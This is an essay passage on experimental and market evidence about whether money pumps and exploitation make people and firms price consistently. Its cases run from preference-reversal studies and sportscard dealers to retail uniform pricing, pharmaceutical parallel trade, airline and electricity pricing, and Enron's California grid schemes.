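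Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tested this in 1985. Their subjects priced the bets in six pairs and chose one from each pair, then did both again. In one group, between the two runs, the experimenters ran the money pump once on every pair where a subject's choice had contradicted their prices. Braga reports the results.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price difference in a reversal, first run | Average price difference in a reversal, second run |
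|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the pumped group and by a ninth in the group that had lost nothing. But the pumped group started with more reversals and finished with almost as many as the other group, so some of its improvement may have been chance. The price differences also narrowed, so even someone who kept reversing would lose less money to the pump.

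Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a harsher design in 1990. Their 83 subjects knew they would have to carry out any trade their answers allowed. Whenever a subject reversed, the experimenters ran the pump with real money and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds.

| People who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
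|---|---|---|---|
| Never pumped before | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |
| Pumped on an earlier pair | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |

The share of all subjects who reversed fell from 35% on the first pair to 8% on the third. On the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who hadn't. People prone to reversals were more likely to have lost money, so this comparison probably understates how much people learned from the pump.

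However, nobody in this experiment played any of the bets, so, as Braga points out, the subjects' preferences among them were irrelevant. A subject could avoid every loss by giving the higher price to whichever bet they had just chosen, even if they had chosen it by tossing a coin. The results show that people can learn this rule quickly and apply it to new pairs of the same kind, but provide little evidence about preferences.

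### Does the lesson carry over?

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who faced a pump in one setting also became more consistent in a setting without one, even when the second setting involved hypothetical choices about the environment. The prizes included experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, according to a summary by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*.

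This is the best evidence that exploitation can change more than people's answers to the exploiter. The subjects became consistent mostly by lowering their price for the long shot, rather than by switching their choice to it or raising their price for the safer bet. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right that people overprice long shots, the subjects were correcting the actual mistake.

But the subjects may have learned only to be wary of long shots. A pump works by selling people the long shot at their own high price, so the obvious defence is to quote a lower one. In a 2007 experiment, Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren found that pumped subjects also put lower prices on unlikely prizes outside the paired choices, where they had no reversal to correct. Lowering those prices would be an improvement only if the subject had been overpricing such bets, and would otherwise be a new mistake.

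Cherry and Shogren also found that hypothetical examples of a money pump had much the same effects on subjects as real losses. A company could presumably teach its buyers the same lesson in an afternoon, without losing money to a broker.

All of these experiments left subjects little room to refuse a trade. Subjects had to honour the prices they gave, whereas a customer who had lost $2 to a stranger in three quick swaps would probably walk away. Loomes and colleagues note that ordinary people mostly meet transparent money pumps in confidence tricks, and suggest that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, protect them better than consistent preferences do. Because the experiments largely prevented subjects from refusing, they probably overstate how often exploitation makes people consistent.

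### Dealers who will swap

Trading experience might make people more consistent even if nobody exploits them. The best-known evidence concerns the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it.

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) gave each participant at a sportscard show one of two pieces of sports memorabilia of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Because the assignment was random, about half should have wanted to swap. Only about 7% of collectors who rarely traded swapped, compared with a little under half of dealers and of collectors who traded often.

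People who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. List tested this in a further experiment and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. In a 2004 study, he gave experienced sportscard dealers mugs or chocolate bars, which they don't trade for a living, and again found that they were about as willing to swap the item as to keep it. A rule that applied only to sportscards wouldn't explain their willingness to swap these goods.

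Experience may have made the dealers less reluctant to trade without changing their taste for mugs. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about the trade itself, such as whether the other party is offering a bad deal. They made some subjects trade away their items in a series of exchanges. In a later test, these subjects no longer favoured whatever they owned.

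It also explains how the reluctance can last. A collector who turns down every swap avoids being exploited but never learns that most swaps are harmless, so the inconsistency remains.

The evidence for a broader effect of markets is mixed. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, studied the consistency of people's choices more generally and reported considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. But in a 2002 study, List had found that even professional dealers with years of experience buying and selling cards could value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some poorer cards added.

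### Learning a value or copying a price?

People whose bids become more consistent in a repeated market may be discovering what they really want. Plott defends this view, which he calls the discovered preference hypothesis. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed that people who aren't sure what something is worth may instead be moving their bids towards the last market price. They call this shaping.

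Many experiments set the price in a way that can make copying look like learning. Suppose ten people bid for a mug and the second-highest bid becomes the price. Most bids are below this price, so bidders who copy it will raise their bids. If ten owners are selling mugs and the second-lowest offer sets the price, most owners are asking for more, so those who copy it will lower their offers. The gap between buying and selling prices will shrink even though nobody has learned anything about mugs.

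Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Thaler ran auctions like these in 2001, along with others in which the ninth-ranked bid or offer set the price. The gap between buyers' bids and sellers' offers shrank when the second-ranked one set the price, but it grew when the ninth-ranked one did, as buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised their offers. If people had been learning what a mug was truly worth to them, their bids and offers should have moved the same way in both kinds of auction.

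Loomes and colleagues (2007) removed this bias by using the median bid or offer as the price. They divided 175 students into groups of five or seven. The students bought and sold an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18 in auctions of six rounds each. At the end, every student chose between the two bets.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between selling and buying prices, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
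| Average gap between selling and buying prices, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual reversals, using selling prices | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals, using selling prices | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversals, using buying prices | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals, using buying prices | 10 | 12 |

The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for the long shot, and by the sixth round the gap in market prices was no longer statistically reliable. But the total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 using selling prices and from 49 to 53 using buying prices.

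An auction probably corrects overpricing but not preference reversals because of the feedback it provides. People who ask too much for a bet find out when the price is announced and they have failed to sell. But if they choose one bet and put a higher price on the other, an auction for a single bet doesn't reveal the conflict. The money pump in Chu and Chu's experiment confronted people with both their choice and their prices, and made them pay for the inconsistency.

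### Too much experience

Market experience can also replace one inconsistency with another. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions. Moderate experience removed the usual preference reversal, but with more experience subjects developed the opposite one, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher.

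Braga and colleagues found that subjects lowered their bids after bad results, with little sign that they copied past prices. A long shot with an 11/36 chance of winning loses about 70% of the time, so its owners will keep cutting their prices. At some point the price will happen to agree with their choices, but if the cuts continue, it will fall too far. An experimenter who stopped when the two agreed would conclude that the market had made people consistent.

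James Cox and David Grether may have seen the start of this in 1996. In their second-price auctions, the share of safer-bet choices that showed the usual reversal fell from 75% to 28% after five rounds, while the share of long-shot choices that showed the opposite reversal rose from 8% to 33%. Braga notes that these subjects played the bets often and began to consider the possible losses only after the first round.

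Seeing results without a market has a smaller effect. In Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, subjects watched the bets play out before making any decisions. This reduced the usual reversals, but they remained more common than the opposite kind.

Some economists doubt that people's preferences were ever unstable. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when subjects had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences with random errors fitted the data well. If they are right, incentives make people report their existing preferences more carefully.

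### Professional traders

If exploitation made people coherent in general, professional traders should be among the most coherent people. Michael Haigh and John List tested this in 2005 with 54 futures and options traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students.

They looked for myopic loss aversion, which combines a strong dislike of losses with a habit of judging each result separately. Subjects chose how much of a fixed sum to stake in each round on a bet with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times as much. Some chose their stake and saw the result every round, while others set one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. A bet loses money 67% of the time in a single round but only 30% of the time over three rounds with the same stake, because one win more than covers two losses.

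In Haigh and List's experiment, students staked about 51% of their money when they saw every result and about 62% when they saw combined results. Traders staked about 45% and 75%, so combining the results raised their stakes more than twice as much as the students'.

Later evidence suggests that traders behave similarly in their usual work. In 2016, Francis Larson, John List and Robert Metcalfe reported a field experiment in which professional traders who received price information less often invested 33% more in risky assets.

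Traders can keep staking too little on good bets partly because they only miss out on a gain, whereas inconsistent prices let other traders profit.

Charness and Neugebauer (2019) found a similar difference in laboratory markets for two shares whose average payments differed by a fixed amount. When the payments always rose and fell together, traders could profit from a wrong price difference without risk, and prices stayed close to the correct relation. When the payments varied independently, arbitrage was risky and prices were inconsistent. These inconsistencies shrank as the markets were repeated, but seemed to persist even with experienced traders.

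### Are teams more consistent than individuals?

Companies usually make large decisions in groups. In a 2012 review, Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter concluded that groups tend to make more self-interested decisions than individuals and to act more as game theory predicts. One reason is that several people are more likely than one person to spot the right answer.

Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin asked people about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and anyone who bet on this belief would be open to a Dutch book. About 58% of people who answered alone made the mistake, compared with about 26% of groups of three. When correct answers earned money, the figures were about 33% and 10%.

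Groups do less well when no member can prove the others wrong. Many people prefer a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. This violates independence, because the second pair is a one-in-four chance of facing the first. In 1999, John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling tested groups and individuals on such choices and found no clear evidence that groups were more consistent. In 2007, Bettina Rockenbach, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Barbara Mathauschek found that teams violated expected-utility theory about as often as individuals, though they earned more on average and took less risk.

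Members of a group can agree that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller without changing what they want. Someone who likes certainty may understand the arithmetic and still prefer the guaranteed £3,000, and colleagues with the same taste have no reason to object.

Discussion can even make inconsistency worse. In a 1980 study by John Mowen and James Gentry, subjects chose between new products to launch, a decision much closer to business than betting on dice. Groups showed more preference reversal than individuals did.

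Groups can also be inconsistent because their members differ. The board with one patient and one impatient director reversed its decisions even though each director was consistent. In 2014, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose when a group whose members differed in patience would receive payments. About three-quarters of them made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. But results depend on how the group decides. In a 2017 experiment by Laurent Denant-Boemont, Enrico Diecidue and Olivier l'Haridon, groups that voted on such choices were more patient and more consistent than individuals.

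These experiments compare teams with individuals, but none ran a money pump on a team. A team would probably notice a pump sooner than one person, since any member who saw the losses could point them out to the others. But the team could then ban swaps back to an earlier supplier without settling its members' disagreements.

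## Do rivals and resellers force a firm to price consistently?

Resellers can make a firm charge similar prices in different places, and rivals can stop it from charging much more than its costs. But neither can do much about a firm that charges everyone the same when it would earn more by charging some customers extra, because the customers keep that money and no outsider can collect it. In two large studies of American retailers, losses of this general kind come to between 1% and 4% of revenue or gross profit, and managers have mostly not corrected them.

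### Different prices can be consistent

Many firms charge different customers different prices for the same thing, which economists call price discrimination. A firm that does this deliberately can be coherent. Suppose a jar of sauce costs a supermarket chain $1 to supply in each of its two stores. A 1% price rise reduces sales by 2.22% in the store with richer customers and by 2.81% in the store with poorer customers.

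A 1% rise earns the chain an extra 1% of the price on each jar it still sells, but it loses the whole profit on the jars it no longer sells. The two effects balance when

p = e(p − c), which means that p = ce / (e − 1),

where p is the price, c is the cost of a jar, and e is the percentage fall in sales. The best prices are therefore $1.82 in the richer store and $1.55 in the poorer one. If the chain charged $1.66 in both, its prices would be equal but its profit would be lower.

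A firm's prices are inconsistent if no single aim and set of beliefs can explain them all. For example, a chain might consider customers' incomes when it sets its general price level but ignore them when it sets prices for each store. To recognise this, an observer needs to know the firm's costs and how its customers respond to prices, as well as the prices themselves.

### Three ways to profit from a firm's prices

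The lorry dealer that bought at 50,000 and sold at 45,000 could lose money to anyone, because it traded in both directions. Most firms only sell their products, so an outsider can profit from their prices only by involving a third party.

Resale is one pressure on a firm to price consistently. Suppose a wholesaler sells a water pump for £80 in Leeds and £100 in Bristol. A van driver can buy pumps in Leeds, carry them to Bristol for £5 each and sell them for £95, making £10 a pump. The wholesaler loses £20 whenever a customer who would have paid £100 buys from the driver instead. The driver profits whether the wholesaler set the two prices by mistake or because Bristol customers will pay more. In the second case, resale pushes the wholesaler away from its most profitable prices.

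A rival can also undercut whichever price is too high. If another firm can supply pumps for £60, it can sell them in Bristol for £95 without knowing what the wholesaler charges in Leeds. Undercutting limits how far any price can rise above a rival's costs, but it doesn't make the wholesaler's prices consistent with each other.

The third way is to buy only what the firm has priced too low. Suppose a courier charges £6 for every parcel, although a city delivery costs it £4 and a remote one costs £7. If it carries equal numbers of each, it makes an average profit of 50p per parcel. A shop with its own van can deliver its city parcels itself and give the courier only the remote ones. The courier then loses £1 on each of the shop's parcels, and will probably notice fairly soon.

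Selection doesn't work on the sauce because it depends on differences in cost, and a jar costs the chain the same in both stores. Both stores make a profit at $1.66. Resellers have no price difference to exploit. A rival could undercut the chain in the poorer store, but it could do that to any shop that charges more than its costs.

### Medicines from Spain and Italy

Prescription drug prices have varied widely across the European Union. Governments in southern Europe have tightly controlled them, while manufacturers in Sweden had more freedom to negotiate. Under EU law, a manufacturer that chooses to sell a drug in one member state generally can't stop traders from reselling it in another, a practice called parallel trade.

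Sweden banned parallel imports of drugs until it joined the EU on 1 January 1995. *Parallel Imports and the Pricing of Pharmaceutical Products* (Ganslandt and Maskus, 2004) studied how lifting the ban affected the prices of 50 of the best-selling drugs, which manufacturers sold in 164 forms and strengths. It tracked prices every two weeks from January 1994 to September 1999. At the start, prices in Sweden differed from those in Italy or Spain by an average of 21%.

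Traders took some time to respond. Only one firm had permission to import by 1996, but ten did by 1998. That year, parallel imports made up 6% of all Swedish drug sales and 16% of sales of the 50 drugs. Even then, traders imported only about 15% of the products in the study.

The estimated effect on prices depends on the method. Between 1997 and 1998, manufacturers' prices fell by an average of 0.3% for products that faced imports and rose by 1.0% for the rest. In a regression that treated the traders' choice of products as random, imports reduced manufacturers' prices by 1.6%. But traders probably chose drugs whose manufacturers had unusual power to raise prices, which would hide part of the effect. When Ganslandt and Maskus tried to correct for this, their estimates of the reduction rose to between 12% and 19%, which would remove most of the original gap.

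The larger figures call for some caution. Ganslandt and Maskus got them by using facts such as the time since a drug's launch to predict which drugs traders would import. This method works only if those facts have no effect on the manufacturer's price except by attracting importers, but a manufacturer may well have other reasons to change the price of an older drug.

### Who kept the gain?

Ganslandt and Maskus also explain why prices might converge only partly. Suppose a manufacturer can sell 100 − p packs in Sweden at a price of p, and packs cost nothing to make. The Spanish government caps the price there at 20, and traders pay 5 to move each pack. Their model then gives these results, where revenue includes the manufacturer's sales to traders in Spain.

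| Parallel traders | Packs imported | Manufacturer's Swedish price | Manufacturer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| One | 25 | 37.5 | 1,906 |
| Four | 40 | 30 | 1,700 |
| Ready to import without limit | 0 | 25 | 1,875 |

If traders could import without limit, the manufacturer would have to cut its Swedish price to 25 to sell anything there, and nobody would then bother to import. If traders' supplies are limited, the manufacturer does better to keep a higher price and give up some sales. Traders were importing drugs into Sweden, which suggests that their supplies were limited.

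In their earlier *Parallel Imports of Pharmaceutical Products in the European Union* (2001), Ganslandt and Maskus attributed about three-quarters of the overall price effect to the lower prices of the imports, and only a quarter to price cuts by manufacturers. They added that the traders' profits, or the resources the traders used up, could exceed consumers' gains.

Kanavos and Costa-i-Font (2005), in *Pharmaceutical parallel trade in Europe*, found that most of the gain from parallel trade went to firms in the distribution chain, and little to health insurers or patients. Traders priced imported drugs just below the local version. *Parallel trade and pharmaceutical prices*, a later game-theoretic study, found in its basic model that the trader matches the local price and the manufacturer doesn't change it. Both results are hard to reconcile with a price cut of 19%. Insured patients usually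 pay little of a drug's price, so a trader who offered a large discount might gain few extra sales.

### Keeping the resellers out

In the example, parallel trade costs the manufacturer between a quarter and a third of its revenue, so it has good reason to respond. It can't raise the Spanish price, which the government sets, but it can cut the Swedish price or make parallel trade harder.

Manufacturers often made parallel trade harder. Ganslandt and Maskus describe evidence that manufacturers limited supplies to foreign wholesalers, and a European court ruled in 2000 that certain quotas were legal. Swedish pharmacies often found imported products out of stock. Oxera's *Parallel trade in pharmaceuticals* (2018) reports that the European Court of Justice, in a 2008 ruling on GlaxoSmithKline's refusal to supply Greek wholesalers, accepted that a drug company must be able to protect its interests.

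Kyle's *Strategic Responses to Parallel Trade* (2007) examined drug prices and sales in 30 countries from 1993 to 2004. Drug companies in the EU appeared to sell different versions of a product in different countries and to withdraw some versions altogether, which left traders with less to resell. They could also choose packaging that made resale more expensive. Kyle suggested that these tactics may help explain why parallel trade had not yet brought prices much closer together.

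These companies stopped their losses much as a betting firm does when it limits each customer to one ticket. They probably had coherent reasons for their prices before the traders arrived, because they charged what each government would allow. Resale pushed them towards equal prices but gave them no reason to become more coherent.

### One price in every store

American retail chains have the opposite problem. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) studied the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains between 2006 and 2014. They also studied about 13,000 drugstores and general stores.

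Within a typical chain, customers' average income ranged from about $23,000 per person at stores near the bottom to about $42,000 at stores near the top. Richer customers were less sensitive to prices. The sauce example uses DellaVigna and Gentzkow's estimates for stores towards the two ends of a typical chain. They calculated that the store with the less sensitive customers should charge 17% more, but the actual difference averaged 0.4%.

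Prices varied with customers' income much more between chains than between stores in the same chain. A chain whose customers earned $10,000 more on average charged about 4.2% more, roughly as the formula predicts. But between two stores in the same chain, the same income gap came with a price difference of only about 0.5%.

Even the 0.5% may come mostly from how the data average prices. The data give an average price for each week from Sunday to Saturday, but some chains change their prices on Wednesdays. Price-sensitive customers buy more on the cheaper days, so their store's average looks lower even if it posts the same prices as every other store. In data from one large grocer, the relation between income and price almost disappeared after a correction for this effect and for discounts.

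DellaVigna and Gentzkow provide a further test with 114 stores that were sold by one chain to another. The stores kept similar customers and competitors, but their prices quickly switched from the old chain's to the new chain's.

The median food chain could have earned an extra $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the best price for each store. Supermarkets keep only a small part of their revenue as profit, so this could be a tenth of their profit or more. The estimate is based on how customers react to weekly price changes, and the estimated loss is somewhat smaller when it is based on quarterly changes.

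It also assumes that rivals wouldn't respond. Committing to one national price could weaken competition, because a chain that can't cut its price in one town gives its rivals there less reason to cut theirs. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which found that national pricing can be more profitable for large retailers. DellaVigna and Gentzkow can't rule this out for food. But stores with no competitors nearby adjusted their prices to their customers just as weakly as other stores did, which is evidence against this explanation.

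### Where the lost money goes

The sauce example shows why outsiders put little pressure on these chains. Suppose each store sells 1,000 jars at $1.66.

| | Profit at $1.66 | Best price | Profit at best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer store | $660 | $1.82 | $669 |
| Poorer store | $660 | $1.55 | $667 |

The single price is too low by about 16 cents in one store and too high by about 11 cents in the other, but correcting both would raise profit by only about 1%. Near the best price, a small mistake costs little, because the money lost on each jar is almost offset by the change in sales. (The chains' estimated losses are larger, probably because customers' sensitivity to the price of a single product varies more between stores than the averages in this example do.)

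The chain's price is too low in the richer store, and customers there keep the difference. A rival gains nothing from this and may be hurt by the low price. In the poorer store, a rival could attract customers by charging $1.60, so it might capture part of the profit the chain loses. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that customers in the poorest tenth of areas pay about 3.4% more than they would if chains set the most profitable price for each store, and that customers in the richest tenth pay about 6.5% less.

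Managers, consultants and analysts gave inertia as one of two main explanations for uniform pricing. Pricing teams have limited time, and a change may create work for departments that gain nothing from it. A former executive said a typical manager's reply to a new pricing method would be, "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science." Chains have also rarely experimented with different prices across stores, so few managers know what they could gain by varying them.

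The other explanation was that customers would object if prices varied between stores. The British supermarket Asda told a competition inquiry that giving up national pricing would be "commercial suicide". DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more. Few shoppers in Ohio know what a store in Wisconsin charges, and the most profitable prices would mostly favour poorer customers. Starbucks and McDonald's vary their prices between branches without much protest, and supermarkets do the same with petrol. Chains with more money at stake also varied their prices more, which fits with a fixed cost of changing the system.

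### The value of one cent

Retailers also lose money on the last digits of their prices. Many customers pay most attention to the first digit, so they see $4.99 as much cheaper than $5.00. In *More than a Penny's Worth*, Strulov-Shlain estimated the size of this effect from sales of 3,500 products at 25 American chains. Customers responded to a 1-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than 20 cents.

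Some prices are hard to defend. A shop that charges $5.09 could cut the price by 10 cents to $4.99, and customers would react as if it had cut it by almost 30 cents. Chicago Booth's *Retailers Underestimate the Power of a Penny in Pricing* reports that only a quarter to a third of prices in an earlier sample ended in 99 cents. In that version of the research, according to Chicago Booth Review, customers treated the extra cent between a 99-cent ending and the next dollar as 15 to 25 cents, while retailers priced as if customers treated it as only 1.5 to 3 cents.

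So the retailers knew about the effect but greatly underestimated it. Marginal Revolution's *Why do so many prices end with 99 cents?* (2023) quotes Strulov-Shlain's conclusion that they rely on rules of thumb and forgo 1–4% of their potential gross profit. A rival that charged $4.99 would win some customers from a shop that charged $5.09. But the rival would gain from charging $4.99 whatever the other shop did, so the shop's mistake gives it no special opportunity.

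Lyft, a ride-hailing company with far more data, made a similar mistake. It wasn't using 99-cent endings before List, Muir and colleagues studied its pricing in *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft*. They examined more than 600 million app sessions, then ran an experiment with 21 million passengers. About half of the fall in demand as prices rose came from sudden drops at whole-dollar prices. John List, who ran the experiments with sportscard dealers, had been Lyft's chief economist, so the company didn't lack expertise.

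Software may make detailed pricing easier. Food Trade News' *Algorithmic Pricing Offers Risk and Reward for Grocery Retail* (2025) describes grocery chains that use software to set prices for dozens of small zones. Retail Brew's *Amazon, Walmart, and Kroger among retailers shifting prices most often* (2026) reports that the data company Decodo counted 116,509 price changes at Amazon in 2025 and 68,926 at Walmart.

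But a retailer can change its prices often without making them more consistent. The chains that DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied changed thousands of prices every week and still charged nearly the same prices in every store. Retail Brew notes that local lawmakers have introduced bills to restrict detailed pricing, which gives retailers another reason to keep their prices simple.

### An airline with three departments

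Airlines have used complicated pricing systems for decades. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) used detailed data from a large American airline to examine its pricing, and found that the airline didn't set prices as a single rational decision-maker would.

According to a published summary of the study, the network planning department decided on flights and capacity, the pricing department set the available fares, and the revenue management department controlled how many seats to sell at each fare. A standard formula then combined their decisions by comparing what a seat would earn if sold now with what it might earn later.

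Suppose the airline can sell its last seat to a tourist for $150 today or keep it for a business traveller who would pay $400. Under a simple version of such a formula, it should keep the seat if the chance of selling it for $400 is above 37.5% ($150/$400). If revenue management forecasts a 50% chance, the airline keeps the seat. But if the true chance is only 30%, keeping the seat is worth $120 on average, $30 less than the tourist would have paid.

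The airline's forecasts were persistently biased, according to an earlier version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing*. The departments also failed to allow properly for one another's mistakes, and the system ignored how the price of one ticket affects sales of another. Correcting only one department's mistakes had little effect on prices or sales, so a manager would have gained little by improving only his own department.

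The betting firm's two desks had a similar problem, but they posted separate prices that a customer could combine. The airline's departments together produce a single fare, so outsiders can't buy from one department and sell to another. They usually can't resell tickets either, because each ticket is issued in a passenger's name.

Passengers can still take advantage of fares that are too low. If a flight from A to C with a stop at B costs less than a flight from A to B, some people book the flight to C and get off at B. Airlines generally forbid this in their terms, which helps them keep their fares inconsistent.

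A rival airline might take the tourist's $150, but passengers seem to get much of the benefit of the airline's pricing mistakes. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that total welfare would have been lower if the airline had priced like a single rational decision-maker. Passengers as a group therefore have no reason to want a more coherent airline.

### Small power companies in Texas

Electricity auctions allow a more exact test, because researchers can estimate a power station's costs and work out its most profitable bid. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) studies the Texas market, where companies stated how much extra power they would sell at each price in each hour. Large companies' bids were close to the most profitable ones. Smaller companies raised their asking prices much too steeply as the amount of power increased, so they sold too little.

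Suppose a small company can produce 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each and the market price is $45. It would earn $1,500 if it sold everything. But if it offers only 20 megawatt-hours at that price, it earns $300. Another company, whose costs are $42 per megawatt-hour, supplies the other 80 and earns $240. The small company has lost $1,200, and its rival has gained only a fifth of that. The remaining $960 is the extra cost of producing 80 megawatt-hours at $42 instead of $30.

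In this market, rivals profit from a company's mistakes, but they have no reason to point them out, and they gain much less than the company loses. Hortaçsu and Puller found that the amount of money at stake affected how well companies bid. A company that sells little power may not earn enough from better bids to pay people to design them. In a working paper, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, they reported that smaller companies moved closer to the best bids over time, though their bidding still made production less efficient.

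Some electricity companies continued to deviate "persistently and significantly" from the predicted bids, according to a 2017 draft by Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues. The later version, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, models companies as differing in how many steps ahead they think. The least sophisticated don't consider their rivals' strategies, the next group assumes that all its rivals are like that, and so on. The paper finds that larger companies tended to think further ahead, and that these differences in ability raised the cost of producing electricity.

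### A new market in Britain

Companies in a newly opened British market eventually did better. To keep the electricity grid stable, its operator pays power stations to stand ready to change their output at short notice, a service called frequency response. When the government deregulated this market, companies had to set prices without knowing how much the operator would buy or what rivals would charge.

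*Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) followed the market for six years. At first, some companies tried out different prices while others hardly changed theirs, according to a 2015 summary by Pakes. Prices then fell and became more alike. By the end of the study, price changes were rare and small, and each company's price was consistent with the best response to the others' prices. When conditions later changed, the companies adjusted "quite quickly".

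Before prices settled, models in which companies learn from experience predicted their behaviour better than a model in which they already know the best response. For example, a company might assume that its rivals will keep bidding as they have in the past, and choose its own price accordingly.

A company that charged too much in this market could see that it had lost business to its rivals. One that charged too little earned less from the grid operator than it could have, but it could find this out by trying a higher price. The food chains had much less chance to learn from their own results, because they rarely tried different prices in different stores.

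### Buying the firm

A rival that can't capture a firm's lost profit by trading can sometimes buy the firm and correct its pricing. In the Texas model, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues found that a merger could make electricity production more efficient if a more sophisticated bidder took over a small company's power stations, even though fewer companies would compete.

A takeover improves a firm's pricing only if the buyer prices better than the firm it buys. The new owners of the 114 American food stores could have set prices for each store's customers, but they gave the stores the same prices as the rest of the chain.

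## Do buyers with inconsistent procurement rules get money-pumped?

Organisations that pay out by a fixed rule are sometimes money-pumped. In the clearest cases, traders sent electricity schedules, a trainload of fuel and consignments of mobile phones round in circles and collected a payment on each trip. Buyers also lose a lot in a more ordinary way, by overpaying for things they actually receive. Most have responded by changing the particular rule or punishing the trader, and few have worked out a consistent value for what they were buying.

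Public bodies are unusually exposed to money pumps, in which the goods end up where they began but the buyer has lost money. A shopkeeper can refuse to serve a stranger who comes back for a third odd swap, but a grid operator or tax office generally has to pay anyone who meets its published conditions.

### Electricity that went nowhere

The California Independent System Operator runs most of the state's electricity grid and, since 1998, some of its wholesale markets. When traders wanted to send more power along a line than it could carry, the operator charged them for congestion and paid anyone who scheduled power in the opposite direction. Traders at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, described a scheme called Death Star for collecting these payments without supplying any power.

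Suppose the lines running south through California are congested, and the operator pays $20 for each megawatt-hour that a trader schedules northwards. A trader schedules 25 megawatt-hours from Arizona through California to Oregon, and the same amount back to Arizona over lines that the operator doesn't control, which costs him $5 per megawatt-hour. The two schedules form a loop, so nobody generates or uses any electricity, and the trader makes $375.

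CAISO's *Addendum to October 4, 2002 Report on Analysis of Trading and Scheduling* (2003) estimates that CAISO may have paid traders a total of up to $21.5 million for such loops between 1998 and 2002, including up to $5.3 million to Enron. These are upper limits because the search also counted companies that were moving real power across California, though it would have missed loops that two companies arranged together. An earlier version, CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), attributes only $484,000 of Enron's income to the routes named in its memos.

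This is close to a textbook money pump, although the operator may have received something for its money. CAISO noted that the loops could reduce congestion charges before the day of delivery, in effect by moving other traders' power onto the outside lines. But its engineers doubted that the loops relieved congestion on the real grid, because electricity often doesn't follow its scheduled route. They also thought the loops made the grid harder to manage.

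The operator dealt with a similar trick much faster. On three days in June and July 2000, Enron scheduled exports that would relieve congestion, collected the payment, and cancelled the exports after the market had closed, earning $54,000. The operator banned the practice the day after the third incident, and it didn't happen again.

Circular schedules took longer to ban. FERC, the federal energy regulator, says that in June 2003 it ordered 67 companies and public bodies to answer allegations about their trading and revoked Enron's permission to sell at market prices. The operator proposed a rule that, as FERC describes it, denied congestion payments to circular schedules. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Compliance Filing, Technical Conference and Section 206 Proceeding* (2005) records that FERC accepted the package containing this rule, with changes, in February 2004, more than two years after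 Enron went bankrupt.

### Selling high and buying back low

Traders made more money from the operator's purchases of reserves, which are promises by power stations to stand ready if the grid needs them. The operator bought reserves a day ahead. A seller could then buy back its promise in another market about an hour before delivery, usually at a lower price. A trader who sold 100 megawatts of reserves at $30 a megawatt and bought them back at $10 made $2,000 and had no obligations left. Like the lorry dealer, the operator bought high and sold low.

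Enron's traders called this Get Shorty. Their memo also described a bolder version, in which the trader had no reserves to sell and planned from the start to buy back the promise.

CAISO calculates that by May 2002 traders had gained $62.7 million from buying back reserves at lower prices and lost $3.1 million when the price went up, so the trade carried only a small risk. Enron made about $5 million, much less than Coral Power's $17 million.

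A falling price doesn't prove that the operator's valuations were inconsistent, since the operator could have learned overnight that it would need fewer reserves. But the price differences were systematic, and traders could predict them well enough to profit nearly every time.

The operator planned to make sellers pay at least the day-ahead price when they bought back reserves, which would remove the profit without requiring anyone to decide what reserves were worth. The trade had already nearly stopped by then. Traders made $38 million from it in 2001 but about $53,000 in the first five months of 2002.

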